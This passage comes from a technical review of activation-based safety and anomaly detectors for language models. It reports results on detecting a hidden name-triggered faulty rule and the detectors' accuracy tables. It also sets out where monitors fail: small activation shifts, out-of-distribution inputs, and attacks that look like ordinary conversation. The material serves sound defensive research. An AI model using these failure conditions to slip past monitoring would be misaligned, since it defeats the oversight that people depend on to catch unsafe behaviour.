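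The detectors were fitted only to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and with Bob-like names, and a good detector would give the questions with Bob-like names higher scores. The Mahalanobis score, computed on the full activation at each layer, averaged an AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral and 74.1% on Llama.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean over all the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried, which mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

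| Task (AUROC, %) | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| Addition | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| Populations of cities | 90.9 | 49.4 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8 | 52.8 |
| Science questions | 52.4 | 41.5 |

When the scores of all layers were combined, the Mahalanobis detector on Llama reached 100% on addition and multiplication but only 51.7% on hemispheres. Llama had never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres or science questions, so there was little to detect. Populations and science questions have another flaw, because nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one. Neither problem explains the results on sentiment, where the models did change their answers with the name but the detectors still did no better than guessing on average.

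The successful results are also open to doubt, because the detectors may have responded to the names themselves. The Mahalanobis score was slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer (82.8% on Mistral) than on questions where it does not (79.0%). On modular arithmetic, Mistral's detectors did well even though the model had barely learned to behave differently. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test, which used only "Alice" and "Bob".

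Part of the pattern is explained by the squared distance between the mean activations for the two sets of names, divided by the total variance. No Mahalanobis detector did well where this ratio was below 1%, and few did poorly where it was above 10%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a squared shift of 36 is almost invisible among 4,096 whitened dimensions, a ratio of 0.9%. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors might be useful in low-stakes settings but are not ready for high-stakes ones.

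### Wide sparse codes

A detector can also use a sparse autoencoder, which converts each activation into a longer list of numbers, called features, all but a few of which are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. If familiar requests have only activated features 3, 8 and 20, a request that activates feature 57 stands out, even if that feature changes the original activation so little that PCA might have discarded the change.

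Johnston and colleagues tested this idea by counting the features that each prompt activated but no trusted example had. On Llama, the count averaged an AUROC of 73.7%, compared with 74.1% for the Mahalanobis score on ordinary activations. The two methods' results correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the sparse features captured much the same differences as the ordinary activations. However, the autoencoders were trained on the model before fine-tuning and may have had no feature for the new behaviour.

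*NExT-Guard* (2026) compares the features that labeled safe and unsafe examples activate, keeps those linked to risk, and tracks them token by token as the model writes its reply. It reuses publicly available autoencoders, so the developer doesn't have to train anything. It often outperformed the safety classifier it was built on, even though that classifier reads the complete text and NExT-Guard saw only part of it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026) also uses wide sparse codes instead of short dense ones, but without supervision. Detection without unsafe examples still depends on the assumption that unsafe requests activate unusual features, and the example of the grandmother's savings is as much of a problem for that assumption in a wide code as in a short one.

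### When harmful examples make the detector a classifier

A detector that learns from unsafe examples is a classifier, so it has the weakness on new data that OOD detection was meant to address. This objection applies to RCS, kNNGuard and *NExT-Guard*.

Dubanowska and colleagues reported in 2025 that detectors of hallucinations, which are claims that a model makes up, fell close to chance on data from outside their training distribution when they relied on hidden states (activations). Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard found a similar drop. Given a passage, a question and an answer, kNNGuard's activation component detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 99.4% on short inputs and 55.6% on long ones. A bank of longer examples raised the AUROC on long inputs only to 60.7%. Length may not be the only cause, because the short examples all came from one collection of questions and the long examples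 from two others, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to the first collection.

Hua and colleagues found a comparable failure with attacks designed to look like ordinary conversation. When the training set contained no such attacks, RCS classified only 11.2% of them correctly. They say the detector then reduces to one fitted only to harmless data. But the training set still seems to have included 1,000 harmful inputs of other kinds, and if so, those examples did not help.

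Detection was nearly perfect after five to ten examples of the new attacks. The paper explains this with a bound on the number of examples needed, but in its illustration the bound is 44 times an unspecified constant, which does not show whether five should be enough. The examples also came from the same collection as the test inputs and may have shared its style. In practice, someone would first have to notice the new attack by other means.

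The objection is therefore correct about what these detectors are, but it is not a reason to go back to using harmless examples alone. On Hua and colleagues' main test, where nearly all the collections were new, comparing two groups clearly beat measuring distance from one. A detector without harmful examples would also have missed attacks that look ordinary and flagged more of the harmless requests that look unusual.

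The two kinds of score could be combined, since each contains information that the other lacks. A service could refuse requests that are much closer to harmful examples than to harmless ones, and send requests that are far from both to a person or a slower check. The medical question at distances 12 and 9 would then go to review instead of being refused. None of these studies tests such a rule, and it would not catch a new attack that lies among the harmless examples.
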